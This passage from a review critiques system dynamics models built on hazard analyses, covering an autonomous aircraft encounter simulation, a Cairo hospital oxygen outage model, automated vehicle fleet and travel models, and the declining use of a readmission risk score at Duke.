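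*An investigation into hazard-centric analysis of complex autonomous systems*, a doctoral thesis by Downes (2013), extended the work. Downes collected the experts' answers and argued that the quality of a HAZOP depends on the participants' experience, and that simulation could supplement this experience. Downes then ran Monte Carlo simulations of an improved model and used the results to set probabilities in the Bayesian network.

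The thesis adds a measure of emergent behaviour, the Lyapunov exponent λ, which describes how fast two nearly identical encounters diverge:

difference after t seconds ≈ initial difference × e^(λt)

If λ is 0.2 per second, for example, a 50-foot difference grows to about 370 feet in ten seconds. A HAZOP team could use high values of λ to identify which encounters to examine closely, because small errors there could have large effects.

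The thesis's abstract mentions no flight test and no design decision based on the model. The two earlier papers report neither, although BAE Systems helped fund the work.

### Current standards and regulators

SAE International replaced ARP 4754A in December 2023 with *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*. On the same day, it published a revised companion guideline, *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft*, which states that other safety processes "may be equally effective".

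Downes and Chung's proposal fits more easily into the revised guideline. ARP4761A defines the preliminary aircraft safety assessment and adds model-based safety analysis, according to *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* by Jama Software, an engineering software vendor. But model-based safety analysis usually means calculating how component faults spread through a system, so adding it is not an endorsement of simulating encounters between aircraft. SAE has also prepared a document on using STPA to support both guidelines. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) presents it as a supplement to the existing methods.

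US regulators may accept simulation but do not approve it in advance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises the methods in both guidelines as valid when engineers apply them correctly, and will consider others. Under its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), manufacturers should show compliance through safety analyses, supported where necessary by "ground, flight, or simulator tests". A manufacturer could therefore include an encounter simulation in its analysis, but would have to justify the model's assumptions and might need tests to confirm the results.

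That guidance covers large transport aeroplanes, so it shows the FAA's general approach rather than the rules for a drone. Downes and Chung's simulation would not satisfy it as published, because nobody has shown that its distance-error limits, delays and turn rates match those of a real aircraft.

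## A hospital oxygen supply: from hazard analysis to simulation

Downes and Chung ran a simulation alongside a table of hazards. In *Integrating System-Theoretic Process Analysis and System Dynamics for Systemic Risk Analysis*, Shaban, Abdelwahed and colleagues (2025) instead derive the simulation from the hazard analysis, using explicit rules to turn STPA results into stocks, flows and delays. Their example is the oxygen supply of a large hospital in Cairo. The oxygen system has automatic alarms and human responders but no AI, so the paper is relevant here for its translation method, which engineers could also try on an automated system.

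Shaban and colleagues conclude that the simulation revealed patterns of risk that were not evident from STPA alone. Their published equations, which are simple enough to work through by hand, don't support that conclusion.

### The hospital and its 2017 outage

The hospital's main source of oxygen is an insulated tank holding 18,000 litres, with two banks of twelve cylinders as backup. Copper pipes carry the gas to the wards. Each ward has a box of valves and an alarm panel that monitors the pressure. If the pressure drops, the panels flash and sound an alarm, or a nurse may notice the drop at the valve box. Maintenance staff then have to restore the supply temporarily, for example by connecting cylinders.

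Part of this supply failed in 2017. The incident report attributed the slow response mainly to confusion among staff. Pressure from management also slowed the maintenance team, and the hospital had not rehearsed for such a failure. However, nurses were quick to care for the affected patients, and the alarms caused no significant delay because the hospital maintained the panels regularly.

Shaban, Abdelwahed and colleagues (2022) had already applied STPA to the system in *A systems-theoretic hazard analysis for safety-critical medical gas pipeline and oxygen supply*. They found 13 loss scenarios and suggested ways to respond faster to an outage. The 2025 study simulates one of these, scenario 11.4, in which staff take too long to restore the oxygen temporarily.

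*Using System Dynamics In Integration With Pha Methodology For Process Hazards Analysis* (Khamis, 2022), a master's thesis by one of the 2025 study's authors, also presents the idea of following STPA with a simulation. It adds a bowtie analysis at the start, which diagrams the causes of a hazardous event on one side and its consequences on the other.

### From STPA results to stocks and flows

The translation has four rules:

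| STPA result | Part of the simulation | In the oxygen model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss scenario | Stock | Number of affected patients |
| Unsafe control action, especially a mistimed one | Delay, or a variable that regulates a flow | Alert delay, response time, repair time |
| Causal factor | Auxiliary variable, which the computer recalculates at every step | Panic, stress, alarm failure |
| Control loop | Feedback loop | Alarms, staff response and restoration of oxygen |

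These rules make a model easier to review. Shaban and colleagues list the origin of all 17 variables and trace 12 of them to particular items in the STPA, so a reviewer can check those links and ask why other STPA items were left out of the model. The remaining five include stress, panic and the number of emergency drills, which the researchers attribute to interviews and group discussions.

However, the rules do not supply the equations. An STPA can show that a failed alarm delays the repair, but the modeller still has to decide whether that delay adds to the others, multiplies them or feeds back into them. The modeller also has to choose which quantities to model, because a loss scenario only describes how something goes wrong.

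An earlier proposal did include a rule for the equations. Jiao, Jing and Pang (2022), in *An Integrated Quantitative Safety Assessment Framework Based on the STPA*, studied the Baoma coal mine in Inner Mongolia, where gas exploded in December 2016. Their STPA found 22 unsafe control actions, which they converted into factors such as "safety perception" and "safety protection". Nine experts compared the importance of the factors on a scale from 1 to 9, and software turned their answers into weights. The ratio of two weights then gave the strength of a causal link:

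effect of factor A on factor B = weight of A / weight of B

Importance is not the same as causal strength. If safety perception had a weight of 0.10 and safety protection 0.05, every extra point of perception would add two points of protection in the model. But experts who say that one factor matters twice as much as another have not said how much, or how quickly, the first changes the second.

The mine's simulated safety level, which has no unit, started at 74, rose to 131 by day 8, fell to 46 by day 38 and ended at 36 on day 120. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data and that there is a gap between the results and reality. The simulation ended with equipment and surroundings in a dangerous state, as the accident report had described, but Jiao and colleagues had also used that report to build the STPA.

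### One scenario, from unsafe action to affected patients

In scenario 11.4, the control action is to restore oxygen by changing cylinders or connecting another pipeline. It becomes unsafe when moving and connecting the backup source takes too long. To simulate this, the modellers needed to know how long each part of the response takes and how long patients can wait.

They held two three-hour meetings with six hospital staff, including the maintenance manager and the chief nurse of intensive care, who each had more than ten years' experience. They also spent six hours on four further interviews with nursing and maintenance staff. The number of patients, 50, came from the bed capacity of the affected intensive care area. The other main settings were largely expert judgements: each patient can go three minutes without oxygen, the repair work takes five minutes, and staff need at least one minute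 to respond.

The model then adds up the delays, in minutes:

panic = 2 / drills per year

response time = 1 + stress + panic

alert delay = alarm failure + panic

total repair time = repair work + response time + alert delay

Stress ranges from 0 to 1, and an alarm failure can add up to five minutes. With one drill a year, working alarms and no stress, panic is 2, the alert takes two minutes and the response takes three. Repair work takes another five minutes, for a total of ten.

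If the total is less than the survival time of three minutes, nobody is affected. Otherwise, the model moves patients from one stock, those not yet affected, to another, those affected:

patients newly affected per minute = share × patients not yet affected

share = 0.3 × total repair time / survival time, up to a maximum of 1

If the repair takes only one minute, the total is six minutes and the share is 0.6. Patients are initially affected at a rate of 30 a minute, but this rate falls as fewer unaffected patients remain. The number affected reaches 23 after one minute, 35 after two and 42 after three.

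### The three experiments

Shaban and colleagues varied the repair work, then the alarm delay and stress, and finally the number of drills. The total repair times below follow from their equations, with one drill a year except in the last row.

| Repair work | Alarm delay | Stress | Total repair time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | None | None | 6 min | Fewer than 45 patients affected |
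| 3 min | None | None | 8 min | About 50 |
| 5 min | None | None | 10 min | About 50 |
| 1 min | 2 min | None | 8 min | Noticeably more than with no alarm delay |
| 1 min | 2 min | Maximum | 9 min | Rapid rise |
| 5 min | 2 min | Maximum | 13 min | Worse than with more drills |
| 5 min | 2 min | Maximum | 9.3 min, with 12 drills a year | Slower rise, fewer patients affected |

A two-minute alarm delay has exactly the same effect as two extra minutes of repair work, because the model simply adds them.

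In the model's equations, alarm delay and stress together do less harm than the sum of their separate effects, although Shaban and colleagues say they do more harm together than independently. With neither problem, 34.9 patients are affected after two minutes. Stress alone adds 2.7 patients and alarm delay alone adds 5.0, a total of 7.7, but the two together add 6.8. Each problem has less effect when the other is present because fewer unaffected patients remain.

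The benefit of drills in the third experiment is also hard to reproduce. The share reaches its maximum of 1 when the total repair time is ten minutes, so longer delays don't raise it. Going from one drill a year to four cuts the total from 13 minutes to ten but doesn't reduce the number of patients affected. Going to twelve drills lowers the share to 0.93, which reduces the number affected by at most about 1.3 patients at any moment. The benefit would be larger if patients could survive for five minutes, the longest time the modellers considered, because the share would then stay below its maximum. The benefit of drills in the model therefore depends heavily on the survival time, which the staff estimated.

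### Extreme conditions

Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, advises modellers to test a model's structure before comparing its output with real events. Setting the oxygen model's inputs to extreme values exposes several faults:

- If nobody raises the alarm, the equations set the total repair time to zero. That is less than the survival time, so nobody is affected. An outage that nobody notices is therefore harmless in the model.
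- Patients are affected immediately, although all of them can supposedly go three minutes without oxygen. In the six-minute case, 42 of the 50 are affected before those three minutes are up.
- Restoring the oxygen does not stop the flow. Whenever the total repair time is three minutes or more, all 50 patients are eventually affected, so "fewer than 45" is a count taken partway through and not the final toll.
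- With no drills at all, the formula for panic divides by zero.

The timing faults would be easy to correct by setting the flow to zero for the first three minutes and again after the repair. In the six-minute case, the final number affected would then be 42 instead of 50.

### What came from feedback

The equations contain one feedback loop, a balancing loop. As more patients are affected, fewer remain to be affected, so the flow slows and the curve flattens as it approaches 50. The loop does not represent how the hospital detects or repairs an outage.

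The paper's discussion describes a loop in which a failed alarm increases panic and stress, which slow the repair further. But in the equations, panic depends only on the number of drills and stress is a fixed input, so a failed alarm cannot change either. A longer repair or a larger number of affected patients does not slow the staff's response either.

These results therefore follow directly from the modellers' assumptions that alarm delay and stress lengthen the repair and that drills shorten it. The simulation converted those assumptions into numbers of patients. That calculation can still be useful, but adding up the delays on paper would give the same ranking of causes.

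A real ward could well have a reinforcing loop. Nurses ventilating patients by hand have less time to call maintenance or fetch cylinders, so each additional affected patient might slow the response to the next. Shaban and colleagues could represent this by making the response time depend on the number of affected patients. A simulation would then be worth running, because nobody could work out by simple addition when the staff would become overwhelmed.

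### Did simulation find anything that STPA had not?

The paper's abstract lists "alarm delays, staff stress, and insufficient training" as patterns that STPA alone did not make evident. But the modellers trace alarm failure and alert delay to unsafe control actions in the STPA in their own list. The paper attributes staff stress and insufficient training to interviews in one place and to the STPA in another. Either way, the modellers knew of them before they ran the simulation.

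The simulation does not reliably supply the timing that STPA leaves out. The modellers entered the three-minute limit themselves, and the model's treatment of time is too faulty to show reliably what happens after that limit.

Engineers can also use simulation earlier, to look for scenarios not yet listed. *Leveraging Simulation and Automation for STPA* (2026), a presentation from an MIT workshop, shows a simulated test case in which a gust of wind leads to a hazard. The analyst can treat this case as the possible start of a loss scenario. The oxygen study instead starts from a scenario that the analysts had already found.

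### Agreement with one incident

Shaban and colleagues compared their results with the written account of the 2017 outage and report two main similarities. The first is that panic affected the simulated repair time more than technical factors did, just as confusion was the main cause of delay in the real incident. But the modellers built this stronger effect into the equations. Panic appears in both the response time and the alert delay, so a minute of panic adds two minutes to the repair, whereas a minute of alarm failure adds one.

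The second is that the number of affected patients grew exponentially after staff missed the initial period for responding. The published equations cannot produce that pattern, because under them the number rises fastest at the start, with no initial period of safety, and then slows.

Even a close match would have been weak evidence. In *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, Barlas built a simulated epidemic to stand in for reality, then built models of it with deliberate mistakes. One model wrongly made immunity permanent, which removed the loop that caused the epidemic's repeated waves. With enough adjustment to its other settings, it still produced similar waves. The mistake showed up only in stronger tests. For example, when Barlas prevented anyone from recovering, the number of contagious people in the simulated epidemic rose sharply and then declined, while the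 faulty model kept producing waves.

There is even less data to check the oxygen model against. The modellers used the 2017 outage to choose the scenario, set the delays and check the results, so it was not an independent test. Many combinations of panic, stress and repair work also give the same total repair time. Comparing the model with the incident could have ruled out a model in which the response was always quick, and it can show that the chosen causes are plausible, but not how much each contributed. It also cannot show the effect of more drills, because the hospital had only one level of preparation at the time.

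Other outages may develop differently. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, examined a hospital that declared a major incident and had to divert patients during the COVID-19 pandemic because of the demand on its oxygen pipeline. The Cairo model has no variable for oxygen demand, so it could not have represented that incident, even if it fitted the 2017 incident well.

### Recommendations

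Shaban and colleagues recommend reducing stress on maintenance staff and holding frequent, realistic drills rather than reviewing written procedures. They also suggest assigning emergency repair teams in advance, simplifying how staff report faults, and making alarms more resilient. The 2017 outage gives some independent support for drills and for easing management pressure, but little for spending more on alarms, since the alarms had worked.

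The model is a poor guide to how many drills to hold, because it can exaggerate the effect of one extra drill. Under its formula, going from one drill a year to four saves three minutes, and going from four to twelve saves only another 40 seconds. But with one minute of repair work, working alarms and no stress, four drills a year give a total of exactly three minutes, and every patient is eventually affected. A fifth drill brings the total just below three minutes, and no patients are affected.

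Shaban and colleagues leave a formal sensitivity analysis to future work. The hospital could test the formula for panic more directly by timing how long staff take to raise the alarm and reach the ward in successive drills. The study reports no such timings, nor any changes the hospital made because of the model.

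## Automated road vehicles, from one junction to a national fleet

The master's thesis *Safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles in real traffic* (2023) turns an STPA of a road junction, shared by self-driving cars and ordinary traffic, into causal loop diagrams. The Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya published it with Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Shaban and colleagues went a step further with their STPA of an oxygen supply and turned it into equations.

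Models of whole fleets do have equations, but modellers have mostly used them to study how many people will buy automated cars and how far they will travel. Both still matter for safety, because the number of crashes depends on the distance travelled as well as on how safely the cars drive.

### A junction without traffic lights

The 2023 thesis probably started from *STPA for Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Traffic Systems* (Ejaz and Chikonde, 2022), a Chalmers thesis that involved the same two researchers, Kun Gao and Lei Chen. Ejaz and Chikonde studied a four-way junction with no traffic lights, where vehicles' paths cross, merge or divide at 32 points. Self-driving cars share the junction with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. The control structure also includes the road authority, which maintains the junction and sets the rules, and the carmakers, who are supposed to tell the authority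 how their vehicles perform.

The analysis identified eleven unsafe control actions, such as a car failing to give way or signalling its intentions too late. It also identified 73 causal factors behind them, ranging from missing lane markings to human drivers who ignore the right of way. To rank the factors, Ejaz and Chikonde drew a network of causes and effects and calculated each factor's "betweenness", which is roughly how often it lies on the shortest path between two others.

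In their text, Ejaz and Chikonde name poor maintenance planning by the road authority as the most central factor and label it CF5. In their appendix, however, CF5 is poor design of the automation by the carmaker, so it is unclear which factor came top. Betweenness also measures a factor's place in the diagram, not how many crashes it causes, and they noticed that broadly worded factors tended to score highest. They recommended adding system dynamics to quantify the causal links. The abstract of the 2023 thesis describes loops but gives no numbers.

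### Tracing a loop

The following loop is an illustration built from Ejaz and Chikonde's causal factors, not a diagram from either thesis. Suppose the lane markings at some junctions wear away:

1. Worn markings cause more self-driving cars to lose track of their lane (plus).
2. More of these failures lead carmakers to send more reports to the road authority (plus).
3. More reports lead the authority to repaint more junctions (plus).
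4. More repainting leaves fewer worn markings (minus).

The loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing. It stops working if carmakers don't send the reports, and this failure is one of the 73 factors. The loop shows that missing reports can allow worn markings to persist, a connection that a list of factors would not show.

Suppose the failures also damage the authority's reputation, which makes it harder to secure a maintenance budget. The authority then repaints less, and more markings wear away. This second loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing.

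The diagram cannot show which loop will be stronger. Suppose ten more junctions than usual have worn markings. If reports prompt three extra repaintings a month and lost funding prevents two, the excess falls to nine after a month. If reports prompt two and lost funding prevents three, it rises to eleven and keeps growing. The arrows and signs are the same in both cases. The diagram also omits how long a report takes to have an effect and how many crashes a worn marking causes, so the authority cannot use it to set a repainting deadline or estimate risk.

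### Six levels of automation in the Netherlands

At Delft University of Technology, Nieuwenhuijsen, Correia and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a quantitative method to analyze the long-term innovation diffusion*, simulated the spread of automated cars through the Netherlands from 2000 to 2100. They used the six levels of automation defined by SAE International:

- Level 0 has no automation.
- Level 1 helps with either steering or speed.
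- Level 2 controls both, while the driver watches the road.
- Level 3 drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over.
- Level 4 needs no driver within set conditions, such as a particular area.
- Level 5 needs no driver anywhere.

Each level has its own fleet, price, stock of knowledge and technical maturity, which runs from 0 to 100%. Sales pay for research, which adds to knowledge, and knowledge gradually raises maturity:

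research spending per year = cars sold per year × price × 7.5%

change in knowledge per year = research spending − 10% of existing knowledge

change in maturity per year = 0.5 × (knowledge / knowledge needed) × (1 − maturity)

The model measures knowledge in euros, with €25 billion needed for level 3, €50 billion for level 4 and €100 billion for level 5.

The automation equipment becomes 70% cheaper with every tenfold increase in maturity. Level 4 equipment starts at €200,000 with a maturity of 0.01%, so it drops to €60,000 at 0.1%, long before the technology would be fit to sell. The rest of the car gets cheaper as the industry gains experience from sales.

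Owners can move only to a higher level:

cars switching per year = (cars at lower level / 10.4) × maturity of higher level × (appeal of higher level / combined appeal of both)

The 10.4 is the average life of a car in years. Suppose there are a million level 2 cars, and level 4 is equally appealing but only 10% mature. About 4,800 owners would switch to level 4 in a year, compared with about 19,200 if it were 40% mature. Their purchases pay for more research, which raises maturity further and attracts more buyers, so the loop is reinforcing.

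### Safety as a selling point

Half of a level's appeal depends on price. The other half is a weighted average of comfort (60%), familiarity (20%) and safety (20%), so safety accounts for only a tenth of the total. The printed formula adds the price, which would make expensive cars more appealing. The text describes the opposite effect, so higher prices presumably reduced appeal in the simulation.

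Nieuwenhuijsen and colleagues gave each automation level a fixed safety rating: 0.01 for level 0, 0.4 for levels 1 and 2, 0.3 for level 3, 0.7 for level 4 and 1 for level 5. These are relative scores, not crash rates, and they state that the model leaves out changes in traffic safety. The ratings therefore only influence buyers. Deaths caused by level 4 cars would not change the simulated buyers' behaviour, because the model includes neither the deaths nor any way for them to change the rating.

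### How the Dutch fleet changes

Nieuwenhuijsen and colleagues compared a base scenario with two versions of "AV in bloom", a scenario with a strong economy, keen buyers and a supportive government. These versions include subsidies of €2,500 or €5,000 per car and a research fund of €1 billion or €2 billion over ten years. The table gives shares of all cars in use.

| Scenario | Level 3 in 2025 | Levels 4 and 5 in 2025 | Levels 4 and 5 in 2050 | Levels 4 and 5 in 2100 |
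|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 14% | 0% | 4% | 34% |
| AV in bloom, conservative | 49% | 15% | 88% | 100% |
| AV in bloom, progressive | 28% | 58% | 99% | 100% |

In the base scenario, level 3 cars are comfortable and cheap enough to sell well from about 2025. Those sales pay for research that makes level 3 better and cheaper, and levels 4 and 5 never catch up. But this result depends on the assumption that each level improves only through its own sales. The researchers acknowledge that the levels share some components. If knowledge also passed between levels in the model, level 3's success might speed up level 4 instead of holding it back.

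The policy tests also depend heavily on the model's rules. A €5,000 subsidy had little effect on levels 2 and 3. It could not have helped levels 4 and 5, because a level qualified only at 40% maturity and neither reached that in the base scenario. Making knowledge transfer from research to products more effective (95% instead of 50%) raised level 4's maturity in 2100 from 11% to 51%, and a €1 billion research fund raised it to 37%. Nieuwenhuijsen and colleagues conclude that knowledge transfer and research funds work better than subsidies. For levels 4 and 5 the comparison is hardly fair, because the subsidy never took effect, while the fund started early.

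For 2015, the last year for which the researchers had data, the model estimated about 235,000 level 3 cars and 6,000 level 4 and 5 cars on Dutch roads, when the true number was essentially zero. It overestimated because its formula allows some sales at any maturity above zero. Setting a minimum maturity for sales would have stopped the simulation from developing new levels, because without sales there is no money for research. The researchers accepted the overestimate and advised readers to look at the shapes of the curves rather than the figures for particular years.

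Nieuwenhuijsen and colleagues also changed every setting by 10% in each direction. Two settings, the life of a car and the growth of carsharing, changed the shape of the results. Carsharing has a large effect because its users give up their own cars, which in the base scenario could cut the national fleet from 6.4 million cars to 1.9 million. They present the model as a way to understand the system, and possibly to help change it later, but report no policy decision based on the model.

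### Travel and parking in Vienna

*Assessing systemic and wider impacts of cooperative, connected and automated mobility* (Zach, Chaudhry and Bijleveld) describes a system dynamics model of Vienna and the surrounding area from LEVITATE, a research project funded by the European Union. In its scenario, the automated share of vehicles is set in advance rather than predicted, and rises from 0 to 100% between years 10 and 30 of a 40-year simulation. The model calculates how this changes people's choice of transport, demand for parking and commuting distance.

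Travel depends on a "generalised cost", which includes the traveller's time:

generalised cost = travel cost + (travel time × value of time) − attractiveness

In an invented example, a half-hour drive costs €3 in fuel and other expenses, and attractiveness is set to zero. If the driver values time at €12 an hour, the generalised cost is €9. In a self-driving car, the driver could work or sleep, so an hour of travel might feel like a loss of only €6. The generalised cost then drops to €6, and people make more trips of this kind. Over longer periods, they can also move house, which changes how far they commute.

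Parking provides a balancing loop. More car trips increase the demand for parking, drivers take longer to find a space, and the extra time discourages some trips. Automation weakens this loop because an empty car can circle the block, park outside the paid zone or drive itself home, all of which add traffic.

Zach and colleagues tested several measures that a city might use against such effects:

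- a toll of €10 for each entry to the city centre
- shuttles to public transport in the outer districts
- parking charges designed to balance how automated cars park
- removal of half the public parking space, or its conversion to driving lanes
- automated ride-sharing that could cover 20% of demand.

In the invented example, the toll would raise the cost of the trip from €6 to €16, far more than automation had saved.

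Other LEVITATE researchers assessed safety with microsimulation, which models individual vehicles on a road network and counts conflicts between them. They used networks from Manchester, Leicester and Athens. The Vienna model takes some travel times from microsimulation but does not calculate crashes.

Zach and colleagues calibrated the Vienna model by adjusting it until, without automation, it reproduced the city's actual split between cars, public transport, and walking and cycling. Many combinations of values could have done this, so they took as many values as possible from statistics and earlier research. When they varied the values, the relative effects of automation hardly changed. They also compared the results with those of a more detailed simulation of travellers in Vienna, but the two models used matching settings, so agreement between them shows consistency rather than accuracy.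 Zach and colleagues say the automated part is still hard to validate against historical data.

The results feed into an online tool that lets city officials compare measures or look for ones that would achieve a chosen goal. Zach and colleagues do not describe any city that had yet used the tool to make a decision.

### Building models with planning agencies

Transport researchers often build causal loop diagrams with the people who run the system. Connected Automated Driving's *System Dynamics Modelling of CAD Impacts* shows a diagram from an April 2019 workshop in Leeds on connected and automated driving. The Volpe Center, part of the US Department of Transportation, tried the approach with American planning agencies in 2020.

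*Automated Vehicle Impacts on the Transportation System* (Smith, Berg and colleagues, 2021) explains why the agencies needed a new approach. A conventional transport plan predicts traffic twenty years ahead and then proposes roads to carry it. But for automated vehicles, planners disagree about which causes to include in the model, as well as which numbers to use.

Volpe worked with one large metropolitan planning organisation, several smaller ones and a state transport department. The agencies wanted to study public transport, including free fares and housing near stations, so the researchers used buses and trains as a stand-in for future automated services. Public transport and automated services both depend on the provider's finances and on where people live. For example, a lower fare attracts passengers but brings in less money from each, which may force the provider to cut the service.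 The groups drew causal loop diagrams and built an initial model that could run simple simulations.

The agencies found that the diagrams helped planners and modellers talk to each other. Participants said the diagrams helped them think through uncertainties and policies, and could reveal gaps in their existing data and models. Smith and colleagues add that when a group has to agree on one arrow on a shared screen, everyone understands the question the same way, even if their answers differ. The team that ran the exercise reported these benefits, which all concern discussion. The report's summary does not mention any road, fare or rule that an agency changed as a result.

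### A simulated taxi service

Volpe then built a quantitative model of a shared automated car service. *System Dynamics Models of Automated Vehicle Impacts* (Smith, Rakoff and colleagues, 2023) describes it from both the passenger's and the company's point of view. As the service grows, it can match cars to passengers more efficiently, so waits get shorter and more people use it. This reinforcing loop competes with two balancing ones. Heavy use can lengthen waits and clog the roads, and the company cannot keep spending more than it earns.

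The researchers calibrated a baseline on data from ride-hailing companies in Massachusetts and Chicago, then simulated automated services in urban, suburban and rural areas. They had three main findings:

- The services were most attractive in cities, to passengers and companies alike, because trips there are closer together.
- Vehicles covered more miles in total, mainly because of induced travel, meaning trips that people make only because travel has become easier or cheaper. The size of the increase depended on how people valued their time.
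- Short waits were possible in rural areas too, except where population density was lowest.

The researchers call the link between dense demand and shorter waits unsurprising. They see the model's contribution as showing the causes of that link and giving planners a way to test policies. The ride-hailing data came from services with human drivers, so they can show whether the model reproduces today's demand, but not whether it correctly predicts what people will do when there is no driver.

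Smith and colleagues report miles, waits and financial returns, but no crash results. The miles are still half of what a safety analyst needs.

### More miles, more exposure

The total number of crashes is the crash rate multiplied by the distance driven:

crashes = crashes per mile × miles driven

Suppose a region has 100 crashes a year, and automation cuts crashes per mile by 40% but also makes travel cheaper and easier, so the miles driven increase by 50%. The region would then have 100 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 90 crashes a year, only 10% fewer. If miles rose by more than about 67%, total crashes would increase despite the lower crash rate per mile.

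The delay before people change their habits makes this harder to see. Suppose crashes per mile fall by 40% within five years, while miles driven rise by only 10%. Total crashes are down 34%, and the policy looks like a success. Over the next ten years people move further from work, and miles driven reach 50% above their original level. Total crashes are then only 10% below where they started, although the cars have not changed.

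Extra miles also come from people who switch to cars from trains or buses, and from empty cars on their way to a passenger or a parking space. An empty car has no occupants to injure, but it can still hit a cyclist. An analyst estimating the harm would therefore need separate crash rates for different kinds of mile and victim. The Vienna and Volpe models could supply some of the travel figures, but the crash rates would have to come from elsewhere.

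Induced travel has benefits that crash counts don't measure, such as letting someone who could not drive before visit friends by robotaxi. But a city that expects 40% fewer crashes because the cars are 40% safer is assuming that people will not travel more, and both LEVITATE's cost formula and Volpe's results suggest that they will.

### Old forecasts and new robotaxi data

The Delft model's projections for 2025, its first date, can now be checked. The progressive scenario projected that 35% of Dutch cars would be level 5 by then, and the conservative one projected 8%, but no carmaker sold a level 5 car anywhere that year. The base scenario correctly projected almost no cars at levels 4 and 5, but it put level 3 at 14%, when carmakers were offering it on only a few expensive models. Some earlier forecasts were even less accurate, including a published estimate, listed by Nieuwenhuijsen and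 colleagues, that put level 3 at 70% by 2020.

The bloom scenarios assumed generous policies from the start, so they were conditional forecasts. The more interesting miss is how automation arrived. Nieuwenhuijsen and colleagues had described two possible paths: cars everywhere advance gradually through the levels of automation, or full automation comes suddenly but only in certain places. They modelled the gradual path because their method did not represent geography, but robotaxi companies took the other, running driverless cars as a service in limited areas. A model of that path would need a stock for the area served and a company-owned fleet.

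Researchers have begun to use data from these services, though often with statistical methods. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) examines why travellers adopt robotaxis already in full operation. *Investigating Robotaxi Crash Severity with Geographical Random Forest and the Urban Environment* (2025) looks at how crashes relate to their surroundings. It cites US government data on 3,566 crashes involving automated driving systems of level 3 or higher between August 2021 and February 2025. Calculating a crash rate from that count would also require the number of miles driven.

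The crash study also warns that automated cars may perceive their surroundings better in some places than others, so a model fitted to one area may fail in another. This is a problem for any fleet model with a single crash rate. In an invented example, a company has one crash per million miles in easy districts and three in difficult ones. With 90% of its miles in easy districts, its overall rate is 1.2. A software update then cuts both rates by 20%, and the company expands until half its miles are in difficult districts. The overall rate rises to 1.6, although the cars have become safer in every district.

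Expansion also affects whether people are willing to ride. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), users had more trust in services that began in limited regions with safety operators on board. But one user saw suspending the service in difficult conditions as giving up, which might reduce trust. A company that stops its cars in heavy rain may avoid crashes but lose passengers. The Delft model does not include this effect, but Clare's model of a single operator treats trust as a stock that responds to performance. A modeller could start to measure how the public's trust responds by comparing ridership records from before and after a suspension.

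## Hospital decision tools that change their own conditions of use

Many hospitals use software that predicts which patients are likely to get worse, die or return soon after discharge, so that staff can step in early. Success can undermine such a tool, because staff may lose interest in it once the problem has eased, and because prevented harm never appears in the records that developers use to judge and retrain it.

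### A readmission score at Duke

In November 2017, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced a score that predicts unplanned readmissions. The score, supplied by the electronic health records company Epic, runs from 0 to 100, with a red alert for high-risk patients. Duke discharges more than 100 patients a day, too many for staff to give each one extra help. It also had a financial motive to reduce readmissions, because Medicare cuts its payments to hospitals that have too many.

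Use of the score later declined. *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Sperber, Haas and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops held to find out why, each with five to ten clinicians. The participants were case managers, physical and occupational therapists, and resident physicians in internal medicine and general surgery. They helped draw causal loop diagrams, which the researchers merged into one. Members of each group then reviewed the merged diagram with hospital physicians and the chief medical officer who had led the effort to introduce the score.

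The Medicare penalty drives a balancing loop. When readmissions are high, managers take an interest in the score, train staff and encourage them to use it. If this works, readmissions and the penalty fall, and managers then become less interested in the score and train staff less. NASA's safety effort faded in much the same way after successful launches.

Perceived benefit drives a reinforcing loop. When staff see the score help patients, they use it more, which gives them more chances to see it help. Participants' accounts suggested that this loop was weak at Duke. Readmissions are fairly rare, they happen after the patient has left the team's care, and nobody sees the ones that staff prevent. Length of stay is much easier to see, and efforts to shorten it can conflict with efforts to prevent readmissions.

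Less use of an alert doesn't always mean worse care. Case managers said they had learned what to look for in high-risk patients and no longer relied on the alert. However, evidence from colonoscopy suggests that clinicians can also become less skilled at working without a tool's help.

### Simulating adoption

The researchers turned the diagram into a simulation with two central equations:

likelihood of use = (trained staff / all staff involved in discharges) × share of discharges at which trained staff check the score

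readmissions avoided = likelihood of use × share of discharges with a red alert × effectiveness

For example, suppose 80% of staff are trained, trained staff check the score at half of their discharges, 15% of discharges have a red alert, and acting on an alert prevents a readmission half the time. Staff then prevent readmissions after 3% of discharges (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.5).

Sperber and colleagues report three runs:

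| Run | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong outside pressure | Untrained staff receive training within a month, and few other priorities compete | Use spreads quickly, then interest fades as readmissions near the Medicare goal |
| Competing priorities | Attention to other priorities rises from 1 to 5 | Fewer trained staff and a smaller fall in readmissions |
| Visible benefit | As above, but staff need to see 3.5 avoided readmissions a month, not 100, to judge the tool a success | Readmissions fall below the goal, and staff stay interested although managers do not |

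The first two runs show widespread and limited adoption. The abstract also mentions conditions that lead to no adoption, but the paper reports no such run.

Training adds to the stock of trained staff, and departures reduce it. Participants saw turnover as one reason for the decline. One doctor explained that residents pass their habits on to interns, so a tool that today's residents don't know about will be unknown in four years. The simulation keeps turnover at 1% a month in every run, so it doesn't show the effect of higher turnover. A simple calculation suggests that if training stopped, 62% of the trained staff would remain after four years at 1% monthly turnover, but only 23% at 3%.

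The runs can show that the loops can produce what staff described, which is all the researchers set out to test, but they are weak evidence of how large the effects would be. The third run depends on cutting the required evidence to about a twenty-ninth of its earlier value, and the researchers report no measurement of either value. The runs also assume that red alerts are never false positives and that heeding one always prevents a readmission. The researchers plan to calibrate the model later.

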